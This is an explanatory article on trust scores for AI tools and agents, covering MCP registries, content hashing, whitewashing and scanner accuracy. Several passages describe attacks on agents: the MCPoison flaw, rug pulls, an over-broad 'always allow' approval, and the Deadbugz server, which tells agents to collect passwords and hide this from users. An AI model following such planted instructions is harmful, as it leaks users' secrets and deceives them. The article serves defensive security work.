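# Trust scores for AI tools and agents: how they are computed, kept current and gamed

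## What trust scores for tools and agents are for

A trust score is a number or category that indicates how much to rely on a tool or agent for a given kind of task. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using other software, for example to look up records, run code or send messages. It does this mostly by calling tools, which are functions that other programs offer, and it can also hand part of the work to another agent. Strangers wrote many of these tools and agents and can change them at any time.

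People have used trust scores for decades. Buyers on eBay rate sellers they will never meet, and mail providers check lists of senders with a history of spam. Deciding what to trust is harder with agents, because an agent may pick a tool and call it within seconds, with access to its user's files and accounts and nobody watching. No person checks the tool's record first, as a shopper can check a seller's before paying. The trust score has to take the place of that check, and it can do so only while it describes the tool or agent as it is now.

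### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. By July 2026, its main development kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' announcement of the latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The three roles in MCP are host, client and server. The host is the application in which the user works, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host creates a client for each outside connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server. An MCP server is a program, often run by a third party, that offers tools to an agent through MCP. It can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The Model Context Protocol architecture keeps the full conversation with the host, and servers should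 not be able to read all of it or see into one another. The host also handles consent and permissions, so the people who build and configure it make most decisions about trust.

To call a tool, the client first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns a definition for each tool with its name, description and input format, and sometimes notes on its behaviour, which the standard calls annotations. The host places these definitions in the model's context, the text the model works from. The model chooses a tool based on its description and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call. The server runs its code and returns a result, which also goes into the context.

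The agent therefore chooses based on text written by the party that wants its business. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that covers this exchange, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The rule is sensible, but it depends on knowing which servers deserve trust, and MCP has no method for working that out.

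Agents can also gain abilities by loading skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code. Anthropic developed the Agent Skills format and turned it into an open standard in December 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Agent Skills*). In this format, a skill is a folder with one required text file. The agent at first reads only the skill's name and description. When a task seems to match, it reads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled scripts it needs. The agent therefore treats a stranger's skill as instructions to follow, whereas it should treat a tool's result only as data.

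People usually find a tool or skill in a registry, a public catalogue of tools, skills or agents to install. The official MCP Registry opened in preview in September 2025. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, an entry gives a server's name, its location and the instructions for running it. The code itself is stored in package registries such as npm and PyPI, or on the operator's machine, where users can't see it.

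The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for delegation, in which one agent hands a task to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the MCP specification, the delegating agent gets a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through. It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A remote MCP server also hides its code, but each of its tools has a declared input format and usually a narrow job, so a caller can at least test it. An agent that accepts requests in ordinary language is much harder to test.

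### One request, followed through

Take Mara, who manages the office of a small firm that sells kitchen equipment. She asks her agent to find the overdue invoices, write each customer a reminder in the customer's own language, and send it. The agent has an invoice tool, on an MCP server inside the firm, and an email tool, on a remote server that an outside developer runs. It has a skill for writing payment reminders, which a colleague downloaded. For translation it delegates to a vendor's agent. Somebody must decide whether to rely on a third party at each of these points:

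1. The firm's administrator finds the email server in a marketplace and decides whether to connect the agent to it.
2. The email server returns its tool definitions, and the host's settings determine whether that text goes in front of the model. Nobody has called the tool yet, but its author's words can already influence the agent.
3. The agent opens the skill. Either it or the host must decide whether to follow the instructions, and whether to run the script that came with them.
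4. The invoice tool returns three overdue invoices, and the agent must decide whether to believe them. The tool may be sound and the contents still suspect, since a customer may have typed the text in the notes field.
5. The agent decides whether to give the translation agent the customers' names and debts.
6. The translations come back. The agent must decide whether to accept them, although the vendor's agent may have used tools and further agents of which Mara's firm has never heard.
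7. The agent is ready to call the email tool. The host or Mara decides whether this message may go to these people, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

Mara may see only the last of these decisions, as a confirmation box. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool call because tools amount to arbitrary code execution, but it states that the protocol cannot enforce this. The other decisions are left to an administrator, a setting in the host or the model's own judgement, and a score could help most with these.

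The email server comes up three times in the list, and a good answer at one point does not carry over to the next. An administrator might reasonably connect the server for newsletters but not want it to handle customers' debts. Risk also depends on which tools are used together, which no score for a single server can capture, however accurate it is. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations treats risk as a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. It relays a reader's proposal that the host should never let one run combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Mara's request combines all three, because the invoices are private, the translations come from outside, and the email server can send data out.

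### Identity, reputation, trust score and permission

A designer of trust scores has to distinguish four ideas that people often use interchangeably. The table applies each one to the email server in Mara's request.

| | Question | For the email server | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is it? | The developer controls the domain in the server's name | Sale or theft of the domain or account |
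| Reputation | What do others report? | Marketplace users give it 4.6 stars | New ratings, honest or not |
| Trust score | How far should we rely on it for this task? | 0.9 for newsletters, 0.6 for letters about debt | New evidence, or the ageing of old evidence |
| Permission | What may it do? | Send to existing customers, after confirmation | A decision by the firm |

Identity is the easiest of the four to establish and the easiest to read too much into. The official registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or an internet domain, and only the owner of that account or domain can publish under the name. This stops impostors, but it does not show whether the developer is careful or honest. The protocol itself lacks even this check. The name a server reports for itself need not be unique, and the specification advises clients against using it to tell servers apart.

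Identity also does not establish permission. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent presents a shopping cart's number to show which cart it means, but the server must still check on every call whether that caller may access the cart.

The confusion between permission and trust has a longer history. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, observe that security engineers long treated authorization as a proxy for trust: once a program had logged in and received its rights, they expected it to behave predictably. With agents this breaks down, because the rights stay fixed while the agent's reliability shifts with whatever it has just read. An agent with the right to read email can use it to summarize a meeting or to collect password-reset links. Their remedy is to compare trust with risk before each action *a*, and to allow the action only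 if

SMR(*a*) = (T_B × T_I) / R ≥ θ

The safety margin ratio (SMR) is trust divided by R, the damage an action could do. Trust is the product of T_B, trust in what the agent currently believes, and T_I, trust in its plan. The agent acts alone when the SMR is above a high threshold (θ), the host blocks it below a low one, and a person decides in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T_B is 0.9 and T_I is 0.8, so trust is 0.72, and that the thresholds are 1 and 2. Reading an invoice, with R at 0.2, gives an SMR of 3.6, so the agent goes ahead. Sending a letter about a debt, with R at 0.6, gives 1.2, so a person has to confirm. The permission differs even though trust is the same, which is a good reason to store the two separately. Trust here refers to the calling agent's own state. A score for an outside tool would presumably enter through T_B, since the tool supplies some of what the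 agent believes.

Shi and colleagues argue that no general method can replace the estimate with a proof that a given agent is safe. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and to take a forbidden action if and only if that program finishes. A checker that could label every such agent safe or unsafe could also determine whether any program ever finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. The argument is valid, but it rules out only a checker that works for every agent. A check of a particular agent can still be useful, and a host that simply refuses the forbidden action need not predict anything. For the many actions that a host cannot refuse outright, such as sending email, it has to rely on an estimate.

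### Who keeps scores today

The official MCP Registry does not keep trust scores. It leaves code scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume little or no moderation. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. A listing is therefore weak evidence that a server can be trusted. It shows that someone controls the name and that the maintainers have not found grounds to remove the entry.

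Marketplaces build on these entries by adding features such as user ratings and security scanning, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators*. The registry's maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch changes about once an hour. When the maintainers delete a server, they mark its entry as deleted and leave each marketplace to remove its own listing. A marketplace can therefore keep listing a deleted server for an hour, or longer if it doesn't act on the change.

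A scanner is a program that inspects a tool's code or definition for signs of risk, and scanner vendors keep grades based on the results. Glama's *MCP Trust Registry* is a small open-source project and hardly an authority, but it is a convenient example. It runs an existing scanner on a server, turns the findings into a grade, stores the grade and publishes it at a fixed address. Scanning and looking up are separate commands, and a lookup returns the latest stored grade. If the server has changed since the last scan, that grade is a stale score, meaning it describes an earlier version or behaviour of the tool or agent it is attached to.

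Companies keep lists in their gateways, the programs through which they route their agents' tool calls. GitHub's setup for agentic workflows, for example, uses a gateway allow-list to decide which tools an agent can see. An allow-list is about the crudest possible trust score, because it has only two values and each directly sets the permission. Finer control has become easier since July 2026, when MCP began to require the name of the called tool in the header of each web request. A gateway can check the name there without reading the message itself.

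An agent, or its host, can also keep its own record of how past calls turned out. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) presents an experimental defence built on this principle, which learns how a server normally responds and compares later responses with that baseline. Such a record doesn't depend on strangers' opinions, but it starts empty for every new server. Public blockchains are the newest place to keep scores, and the main attempt is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum.

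### Why one approval is not enough

Rostamzadeh and colleagues find that current agents are built on the assumption that a tool stays the same after installation, so approving it once is enough. They cite a 2025 flaw nicknamed MCPoison, in which agents inside a code editor kept trusting a tool configuration that the user had approved, even after someone had altered the program behind it.

At least four things can change after Mara's administrator approves the email server. The developer can release a new version of the tool, as happened with postmark-mcp, an email package that turned harmful in an update. The developer can sell the project or lose control of the account, and the registry's check on the name will still succeed because the new owner controls it. The machine the server runs on can move to another company, or an intruder can take it over. A software library the server depends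 on can also change without the developer writing any code.

MCP gives the host only partial warning of any of this. A server may change its list of tools over time, and if it supports notifications, it should tell subscribed clients when the list changes. But if a developer rewrites a tool's code without changing its definition, clients get no notification, and the host can see only what the server returns, not the code that produced it.

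Asking Mara to approve every call would not solve the problem, since she cannot inspect the code either and would probably soon be clicking without reading. Freezing every tool at the version she approved would block updates, most of which are harmless and some of which repair security holes, and nobody can freeze a server that runs on someone else's machine. If somebody keeps a score current, the host can ask her again only when the evidence has changed or the stakes are high.

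Some changes are deliberate attacks on the trust a tool has already earned. In a rug pull, someone makes a harmful change to a tool after users have approved it. Other attacks target the record used to calculate the score. Sybil identities are many accounts that one party runs to pose as independent raters. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Name checks like the official registry's mean that Sybil identities and whitewashing take slightly more work, but one person can own any number of domains and easily open new accounts.

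## Deciding what the score is attached to

Mara's administrator wants to record that the email server is good for newsletters. Before choosing a score, the administrator has to decide what it describes. It could be the developer who publishes the server, the name in the registry, the exact release somebody tested, or the program now running at a particular web address. For the translation vendor's agent, it could be the account the agent uses to take on work.

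The table shows what happens to an existing score when something changes. "Kept" means the old score still applies, and "reset" means the item counts as new.

| The score belongs to | The code changes | The owner changes | The hosting changes | A dependency changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher | Kept | New owner's score applies, unless the buyer took over the whole account | Kept | Kept |
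| A package name | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| An exact version | Reset | Kept | Kept | Reset only if the version record covers dependencies |
| A running server | Kept | Kept | Reset if the address changes | Kept |
| An agent's account | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Keeping a score after a change is often right. A server's record usually still applies after it moves to another data centre, and a tested release does not get worse because its author sells the project. The column for code is more worrying, because four of the five choices let an old score cover a program that nobody has examined.

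### How each choice fails

A publisher's score is most useful when a package is new and there is little other information about it. But it applies one record to everything the publisher makes, and it requires an identifiable publisher. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, looked at MCP packages and found that 84% of those with a known number of maintainers list only one. Of the packages with an identifiable owner, 92% did not match a GitHub-verified organization, and even a match shows only that the organization controls a domain.

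Publisher names can also mislead. On ClawHub, a marketplace for skills and plugins, the prefix of a plugin's name is supposed to identify its publisher. But HEAL Security reports that outside accounts published 23 plugins under reserved prefixes, including ClawHub's own. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that the researchers who discovered this found no malicious code in the plugins. Still, a score looked up by prefix would have rated the outsiders' plugins as if the official team had published them.

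A package name is the most convenient choice because people search by name and marketplaces list packages that way, but the name often only points to a location. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, studied 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces, two of which list skills that remain in outside repositories. They found 121 listed skills in seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could have taken over. One of the skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations. The listings would have looked the same after a takeover. *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a post by the security vendor AIR, reports much larger figures from the firm's earlier work, with 925 skills hijacked through their repositories and 134,000 agents affected.

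A tool's name may be ambiguous even within one session. If two connected servers offer tools with the same name, the host may call the wrong one, according to *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025). The score the agent looked up would then belong to a different tool from the one that ran.

If the score is attached to an exact version, new code always resets it, so even a good tool never builds up much of a record if it has weekly releases. The user also has to keep the tool on the scored version. Skills are usually static files that somebody must update by hand, but an MCP server configured to use the latest release fetches new code whenever the agent loads it, as Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* notes.

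For a remote server, the administrator may have only the address to identify it by. A score for the address at least describes the service the agent connects to. But the developer can replace the program behind the address without the administrator seeing, and a stranger can take over a lapsed domain. Even more can change unseen behind an agent's account, because the vendor may swap the language model, its instructions or the other agents it uses. Accounts can also be transferred to new owners, which ERC-8004 permits by design.

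A sensible solution is to attach each piece of evidence to the narrowest thing it concerns. A scan is evidence about one version, an outage is evidence about a running server, and a broken promise to customers is evidence about a publisher. The score for a particular call can draw on all of them. When a new release comes out, the old scan no longer counts, but the publisher's years of good conduct still do.

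### MCPoison, an approval tied to a name

The MCPoison flaw (CVE-2025-54136) arose because Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, attached a user's approval to the wrong thing. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared.

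Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval only to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command without prompting for approval again, and reran it each time the colleague opened the project. In a demonstration, the researchers gained lasting remote control of the colleague's machine.

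They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. The official record at GCVE (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and below as vulnerable. Tenable rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and reports no attacks before disclosure. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

An approval can also be too broad when the tool has not changed. The security vendor OX Security tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with a malicious server that first asked for a harmless file. The user chose "always allow" with that file in mind, but the approval covered every later request. The server then asked for a file of the kind that often holds passwords and got it without another prompt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Anthropic replied that this was the documented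 behaviour.

### Content hashing step by step

Cursor's correction amounts to comparing an entry's contents as well as its name. The general technique is content hashing. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct different data that gives it too. A host can use this to tie an approval, and the score behind it, to exactly what the user approved:

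1. At approval, the host collects everything it can see that shapes the tool's behaviour. This includes the tool definitions, any ready-made prompts the server offers, and the command that starts it. For a server on the user's machine, it also includes the code and the exact versions of the libraries it needs.
2. The host puts this material into a fixed order and format. Otherwise a server that merely lists its tools in a different order would seem to have changed.
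3. It calculates a separate hash for each part and stores the hashes with the approval and the score. With separate hashes it can tell later whether the code changed or only a description.
4. At each load, and whenever the server sends its definitions again, the host recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones.
5. If they all match, the approval and the score stand. If any differs, the host treats the tool as a new item: it keeps the new definitions away from the model, withdraws the old score, and asks for a new scan or a new approval.

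The repeated comparison in step 4 matters because a server can change its definitions mid-session. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a malicious server that offered to format and summarize text. Its definitions were harmless until a client had made three calls. After that, they contained instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. The code never changed, so a hash of it would have matched every time. A hash of the definitions would have caught the change if the client compared again when it refreshed them. The server also delivered the harmful text through its ready-made prompts, which is why those belong in step 1.

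A stored hash is useful only if a program checks it. Many marketplaces and companies pin plugins, which means they record the hash of a reviewed version and tell the agent to install only that version. In September 2026 AIR reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code while the pin still looked correct. According to AIR, only an update to the agent itself fully restores the guarantee. AIR has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, because it sells products that it says protected its customers, but the design error is easy to understand and test for.

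Hashes also let marketplaces pool their evidence. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded about 296,000 skills from four sources and used content hashes to remove about 58,000 duplicates, leaving 238,180 to analyse. A scan result stored under a skill's hash would apply to every copy, whatever its name.

The drawback is false alarms, since correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash just as adding a hidden instruction does. Mara's host could first scan the changed part automatically and involve a person only if the scan finds something or the tool has dangerous permissions, instead of showing her a confirmation box for every change.

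### What a matching hash misses

The largest gap is code that runs on the publisher's own machines, because a host cannot see it and so cannot hash it. The developer of Mara's email server could start sending a copy of every email to another address, and the definitions would still match.

A hash of the tool also does not cover what the tool returns, such as text that a customer typed into an invoice's notes field. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) points out that agents gather much of what they depend on while they run, including retrieved documents and tools they select themselves. An attacker can therefore compromise an agent without changing any source code, and Step 5 would not flag the attack.

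A match also does not show that the approved version was any good. OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX found a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, against 93% of npm packages. It also reports that 67% ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure, where outsiders cannot verify the deployed code, and that 82% were malicious in their first observed version.

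These percentages have different denominators, and none is the full 542,207. The 70% is a share of MCP servers, as the 67% appears to be, and the 93% is a share of npm packages. The magazine does not say whether OX calculated these three from every item it analysed or only from those it had flagged as suspicious. The 82% must be a share of the components that OX judged malicious, probably the MCP servers among them, because otherwise more than four in five MCP servers would be harmful.

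The difference matters for estimating how often the code can be hashed. Reco, another security vendor, examined 500 publicly available MCP servers and found that just over a quarter expose a network endpoint rather than running locally, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*. If OX's 67% describes only flagged servers, both results may be right, with remote hosting more common among suspicious servers. If it describes all servers, the two vendors must have drawn very different samples or counted different things. Until OX's denominator is clear, the 67% is a poor estimate for MCP servers in general.

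The 82% is still informative. Most of the malicious components in that group had no clean version to compare them with, so a hash taken at approval would have kept matching. Hashing could have exposed at most the 18% that turned harmful later. It is still an important defence, because one popular package that turns harmful can reach more people than many that few people install. But somebody also has to examine the first version, including its text as well as its code. Among the MCP servers OX flagged, 22% contained harmful instructions aimed at the model, and 16% ran code during installation or import.

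### The identity tiers in AGTP-TRUST

When the code is out of reach, a score has to rest more heavily on who runs the server or agent. AGTP-TRUST is a proposal for doing this with agents. It belongs to AGTP, a proposed protocol for communication between agents, and Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, sorts agents into three tiers by how well their owners have established their identity:

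- Tier 1 (verified) requires cryptographic proof at registration. The owner can demonstrate control of an internet domain, have the registration entered in a transparency log that anyone with access can check, or combine control of a domain with a signature from a blockchain address.
- Tier 2 (org-asserted) covers agents whose owners name an organization without proving the connection. These agents carry a warning, and without a further certificate they may do little more than answer queries.
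- Tier 3 (experimental) is for development and testing only.

The tier is separate from the trust score, which rates the agent's behaviour from 0 to 1. In Hood's examples, a Tier 1 agent may score 0.30 because of a poor history and a Tier 2 agent 0.85 because of a good one. The issuer signs the score together with the time it was calculated. Anyone relying on the score should reject it if it is older than a set limit, and the suggested limits range from 24 hours for reading data to 30 seconds for purchases. The score is attached to the agent's permanent identifier, so an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model keeps its old score until the issuer recalculates it.

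Hood compares this arrangement to credit bureaus. A bureau collects evidence about a person from many lenders, calculates a score by a formula it keeps private, and sells the result to others, who decide which bureau to believe. AGTP-TRUST standardizes the identifiers, the evidence and the format of the score, and leaves the formula to competing providers. Hood invites existing bureaus to take part. Two issuers can therefore give the same agent 0.4 and 0.8 and both comply with the specification, so a score means little without its issuer's name.

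The proposal has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Hood, who works at the company Nomotic, submitted it independently and seeks only informational status for it. Hood described the first version, published in May 2026, as an early working draft with placeholders for the method of calculation. The June 2026 version, which expires on 30 December, added the credit-bureau comparison. Under the IETF's standard notice, people may cite such drafts only as work in progress.

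The comparison with credit scores is weakest at the identifier, because an agent's owner can register a new one. A credit score follows a person because a government issues the number behind it and people cannot easily get another.

### Whitewashing and the newcomer's score

Whitewashing pays whenever a fresh start is worth more than it costs. Let V(*s*) be what a publisher can expect to earn in future with a score of *s*, and let *c* be the cost of a new identity. A publisher with a bad score *b* gains by coming back as a newcomer with score *n* if

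V(*n*) − *c* > V(*b*)

To remove the temptation, the designer has to keep the difference between V(*n*) and V(*b*) no larger than *c*. When new identities are almost free, *c* is close to zero, and a newcomer's score cannot be worth much more than a known offender's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server earns $100 a month with a score of 0.3 and $400 with a score of 0.5. Over a year the better score brings in $3,600 more, while a new domain might cost $15.

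AGTP-TRUST has this problem. Hood recommends that new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60, so the verified agent with 0.30 in Hood's example could get a higher score by registering again. The draft's list of security threats includes forged, replayed and inflated scores but not re-registering to escape a low score. Its starting range is safe only if registration is expensive or if users of the scores treat 0.30 much like 0.50.

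Starting everybody near the bottom solves the problem, but honest newcomers then get no work and so never build a record. A designer can instead raise *c*, for example by requiring proof of a registered company or a deposit that an offender forfeits, although this also keeps out hobbyists who write useful tools. For many tools it may be best to give newcomers work where a bad score would hardly matter. Mara's firm could let a new email server send test messages to Mara herself for a month. This would let an honest developer build a record and would be of almost no use to an offender who has taken a new name.

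Hashes help a little against whitewashing, because an unaltered package still matches its old record when it returns under a new name. But changing one character breaks the match, and new names are easy to create. The account behind Deadbugz, for example, created 21 repositories in one day.

Treating every changed version as a new item creates a loophole. If new versions start at 0.5, the developer of a tool that scores 0.2 can more than double its score by adding a space to the description. A reset should therefore never raise a score. The new version can start at the old score or the newcomer's score, whichever is lower. A tool at 0.9 then falls to 0.5 after a change, while a tool at 0.2 stays there until new evidence, such as a scan that confirms a repair, justifies a higher score.

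## Choosing evidence about a tool or agent

Once Mara's administrator has decided what a score describes, the firm needs evidence to compute it. Some evidence, such as user ratings and download counts, comes from strangers. The firm, or a service working for it, can also gather first-hand evidence by examining the tool or watching it work. The table compares the five main kinds of evidence. Its entries are rough judgements, and a particular tool may differ.

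| Evidence | What it helps predict | Cost to collect | Cost to fake | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and signatures | Whether the code came unaltered from the stated source | Low, if the publisher signs releases | High to forge, but an attacker can sign harmful code of their own | Holds for that release and does not cover the next |
| Scans of code and definitions | Known coding flaws and some hidden instructions | Low per scan, high once people check the alerts | Low to moderate | Expires when the code, a definition or a dependency changes |
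| Test probes | Whether the tool does what its definition promises | Moderate, and a probe can have real effects | Low, if the tool can recognize a test | Expires with any change, which may be invisible on a remote server |
| Logs of calls made | How the next similar call will turn out | Low, but slow to build up | High, because the attacker must first do real work | Gradually, or at once if the tool changes hands |
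| Uptime and error rates | Whether the tool will answer | Very low | Nothing, because a malicious tool can really be reliable | Within days or weeks |

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool call into four parts, which help show what each kind of evidence leaves out: the tool's definition *d*, the inputs *x*, the output *y*, and the trace τ, everything the program did while it ran, such as opening files or contacting other machines. The agent sees *d*, *x* and *y*, but the trace stays on the machine where the tool runs unless someone there records it. If a server returns a correct answer and also copies the data elsewhere, ordinary probes and call logs show nothing wrong. A code scan can reveal what the trace might contain, but only if the scanned code is the code that runs.

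The strongest common evidence of provenance is a build attestation, a signed record that links a published package to its source code and the process that built it. Few MCP servers have one. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports on 74,101 servers indexed by Schipper's own scanning service, MCP Observatory. Only 5,143 were on npm or PyPI, where a publisher can attach an attestation, and 2,122 had one. Users need other evidence of provenance for the remaining 97% of indexed servers.

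### Reliability and honesty

Suppose an email server handles 10,000 messages in a month and delivers 9,990 of them within a second, but also sends a copy of every message to its developer. A hobbyist's rival server makes no copies but fails 5% of the time. An agent that chooses by the success rate in call logs will pick the dishonest server, at 99.9%, over the honest one, at 95%, and any invoices it sends will be copied to the developer. That developer has a strong reason to keep the server fast and available, because an outage would drive users away.

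A score should therefore record reliability and honesty separately. Let *r* be the probability that a call works, and *h* the probability that the tool does nothing its user would object to. The dishonest server has an *r* of 0.999 and an *h* of 0. The average is about 0.5, which makes it look like a mediocre tool that might do for minor jobs. But uptime doesn't make up for the copying, because a user can usually retry a failed call but can't get a leaked customer list back.

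According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), AgentTrust, an open-source framework for testing agents, leaves tool calls that return an error out of its scores because they reflect the backend's reliability, not the agent's conduct.

MCP servers are often unavailable. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 live servers on the public internet, and 41.6% of them had disappeared by the next measurement three days later. Padilla reads this as a sign that developers deploy quickly without security review. That may be so, but harmless weekend experiments disappear just as fast, and some operators may have blocked the tester. The finding is good evidence that a newly found server may be gone next week, but we can infer little from it about anyone's intentions.

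Error rates can still help show when to retest a server, because a sudden rise may mean that it has new code or a new owner. MCPShield, which Zhou and colleagues propose, includes error spikes among the signals its reviewer can report.

A server can be honest and always available but still carelessly written, with a flaw that lets an outsider read its users' files. Most scanner alerts concern flaws of this kind.

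### Why scanners disagree so widely

Two figures from 2026 on the risk of MCP servers seem to contradict each other. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but Schipper's scanner put 63% in its lowest risk band.

Chen and colleagues set out to test the scanners as well as the servers. Earlier assessments had mostly run scanners on a handful of servers, because it takes work to get someone else's server running. The team collected 113,927 servers, or 64,611 after removing duplicates, and used AI agents to get them running. The agents worked out what environment each server needed, tried to build it, diagnosed the errors and tried again. The team then exchanged real protocol messages with the servers to check that they worked. More than 37,288 ran well enough to test, compared with 16,356 in the project's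 first release, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had described seven months earlier in *MCPZoo*.

The team ran existing scanners on this collection and checked a sample of the alerts by hand. Fewer than half were correct, and results were inconsistent across scanners. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scanners' signals are unreliable, so the 96.89% figure is a poor estimate of how many servers are dangerous.

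The share of servers with a real problem can be higher than the share of alerts that are correct, because one server can have many alerts. If each alert had a 45% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a server with five alerts would have a 95% chance of at least one real problem. In practice alerts are not independent, since a scanner that misreads one line will probably misread similar lines.

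The share of servers rated risky also depends on the number of scanners. Suppose five scanners each flag half of all servers at random. If one alert is enough to make a server "risky", together they will label 97% of servers risky, even though their alerts contain no information about risk. A single scanner that grades by severity will give a much lower figure. Schipper's scanner reported 45,525 safety findings, more than half of which were one code pattern of the lowest severity. An any-alert rule would count every server with that pattern as risky, while a graded scale can leave the pattern in the lowest band.

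The studies differ most in what they count as a problem. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran code analysers on 222 repositories and counted any weakness that matched a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. Padilla sent test requests to 414 live servers and counted flaws serious enough to report. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser for Trend Micro, used an AI agent to search about 19,000 repositories, and people checked some of its claims. Schipper also cites *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, which studied 67,057 registry entries with its own tool and flagged only 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions.

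| Source | What counted as a problem | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A risk reported by existing scanners | 96.89% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Any catalogued coding weakness | 86% |
| Schipper | Any safety finding from one scanner | 24% |
| Padilla | A reportable flaw in a live test | At most 16% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | A flaw that people would confirm | About 3% |
| *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* | A vulnerability found by the study's own tool | 1.2% |

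The samples also differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the share mostly falls as the test gets stricter. None of the rows measures malice. A user who sees "risky" on a scanner's page needs to know which of these tests the scanner applied.

The 3% is an estimate based on a sample. Oliveira and Fiser's agent first reported 17,558 flaws, and a second pass with stricter instructions cut these alerts to just over 15,000. Another AI agent reviewed a random 2,287 of them and kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser checked those 438 by hand and confirmed 93, or about 4% of the sample. They applied this 4% to the 19,000 repositories and estimated about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But the 4% is a share of alerts, so it should be applied to the 15,000 alerts, which gives about 610 flaws, or roughly one for every 31 repositories. The true number could be higher,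 because nobody checked the 1,849 alerts that the last agent rejected.

### Where false alarms come from

An agent that looked for flaws in code ignored the code's context in more than half of the 438 alerts that Oliveira and Fiser checked. It sometimes warned that a flaw would let somebody write to a database, although the tool already allowed that. It also flagged missing logins in 17% of instances after the researchers had told it to ignore them.

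Simpler scanners, which search for suspicious words, have a similar problem. Cankurt, in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, reviewed 27 such alerts from a test of 33 servers and judged six to be genuine concerns. Eight alerts warned of prompt injection (text that tries to take control of the model), but all eight came from ordinary instructions to call one function before another. Nine more concerned a browser tool that takes screenshots and runs scripts, which is what users install it to do.

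A scanner's maker can reduce the harm from false alerts by publishing how often each rule is right. SpiderRating reports that 1.2% of its prompt-injection alerts and 0.5% of its data-theft alerts were true positives. Both rules were kept but marked as low-confidence. A score that counts such alerts without this information would penalize a server heavily for alerts that are almost all false.

### Nothing found, or nobody looked

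Schipper points out that scanner dashboards usually show the same reassuring green whether a scan found nothing or never took place. His service had not read the source code of 7,889 of its 74,101 servers. Of these, 1,944 would have received one of its two best grades, but the service labels them "insufficient evidence" instead. Another 101 had a poor grade, which is a minimum level of risk because reading the code could only add problems.

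About 42% of the unique servers that Chen and colleagues collected may not have run well enough to test. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) reports that many repositories failed in its tests because of missing dependencies or build scripts, or an unclear way to start the program. Repositories that were not dedicated servers did worst. A failed start is not evidence about a tool's honesty, so it should not change that part of the score.

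Even a full reading of the source code may not show what is running on the server the agent connects to. Padilla notes that the operator can run a different version from the public code, wrap the server in other software or change its settings. A scan of the email server's public repository describes the remote service only if the two match, and the score should record that assumption.

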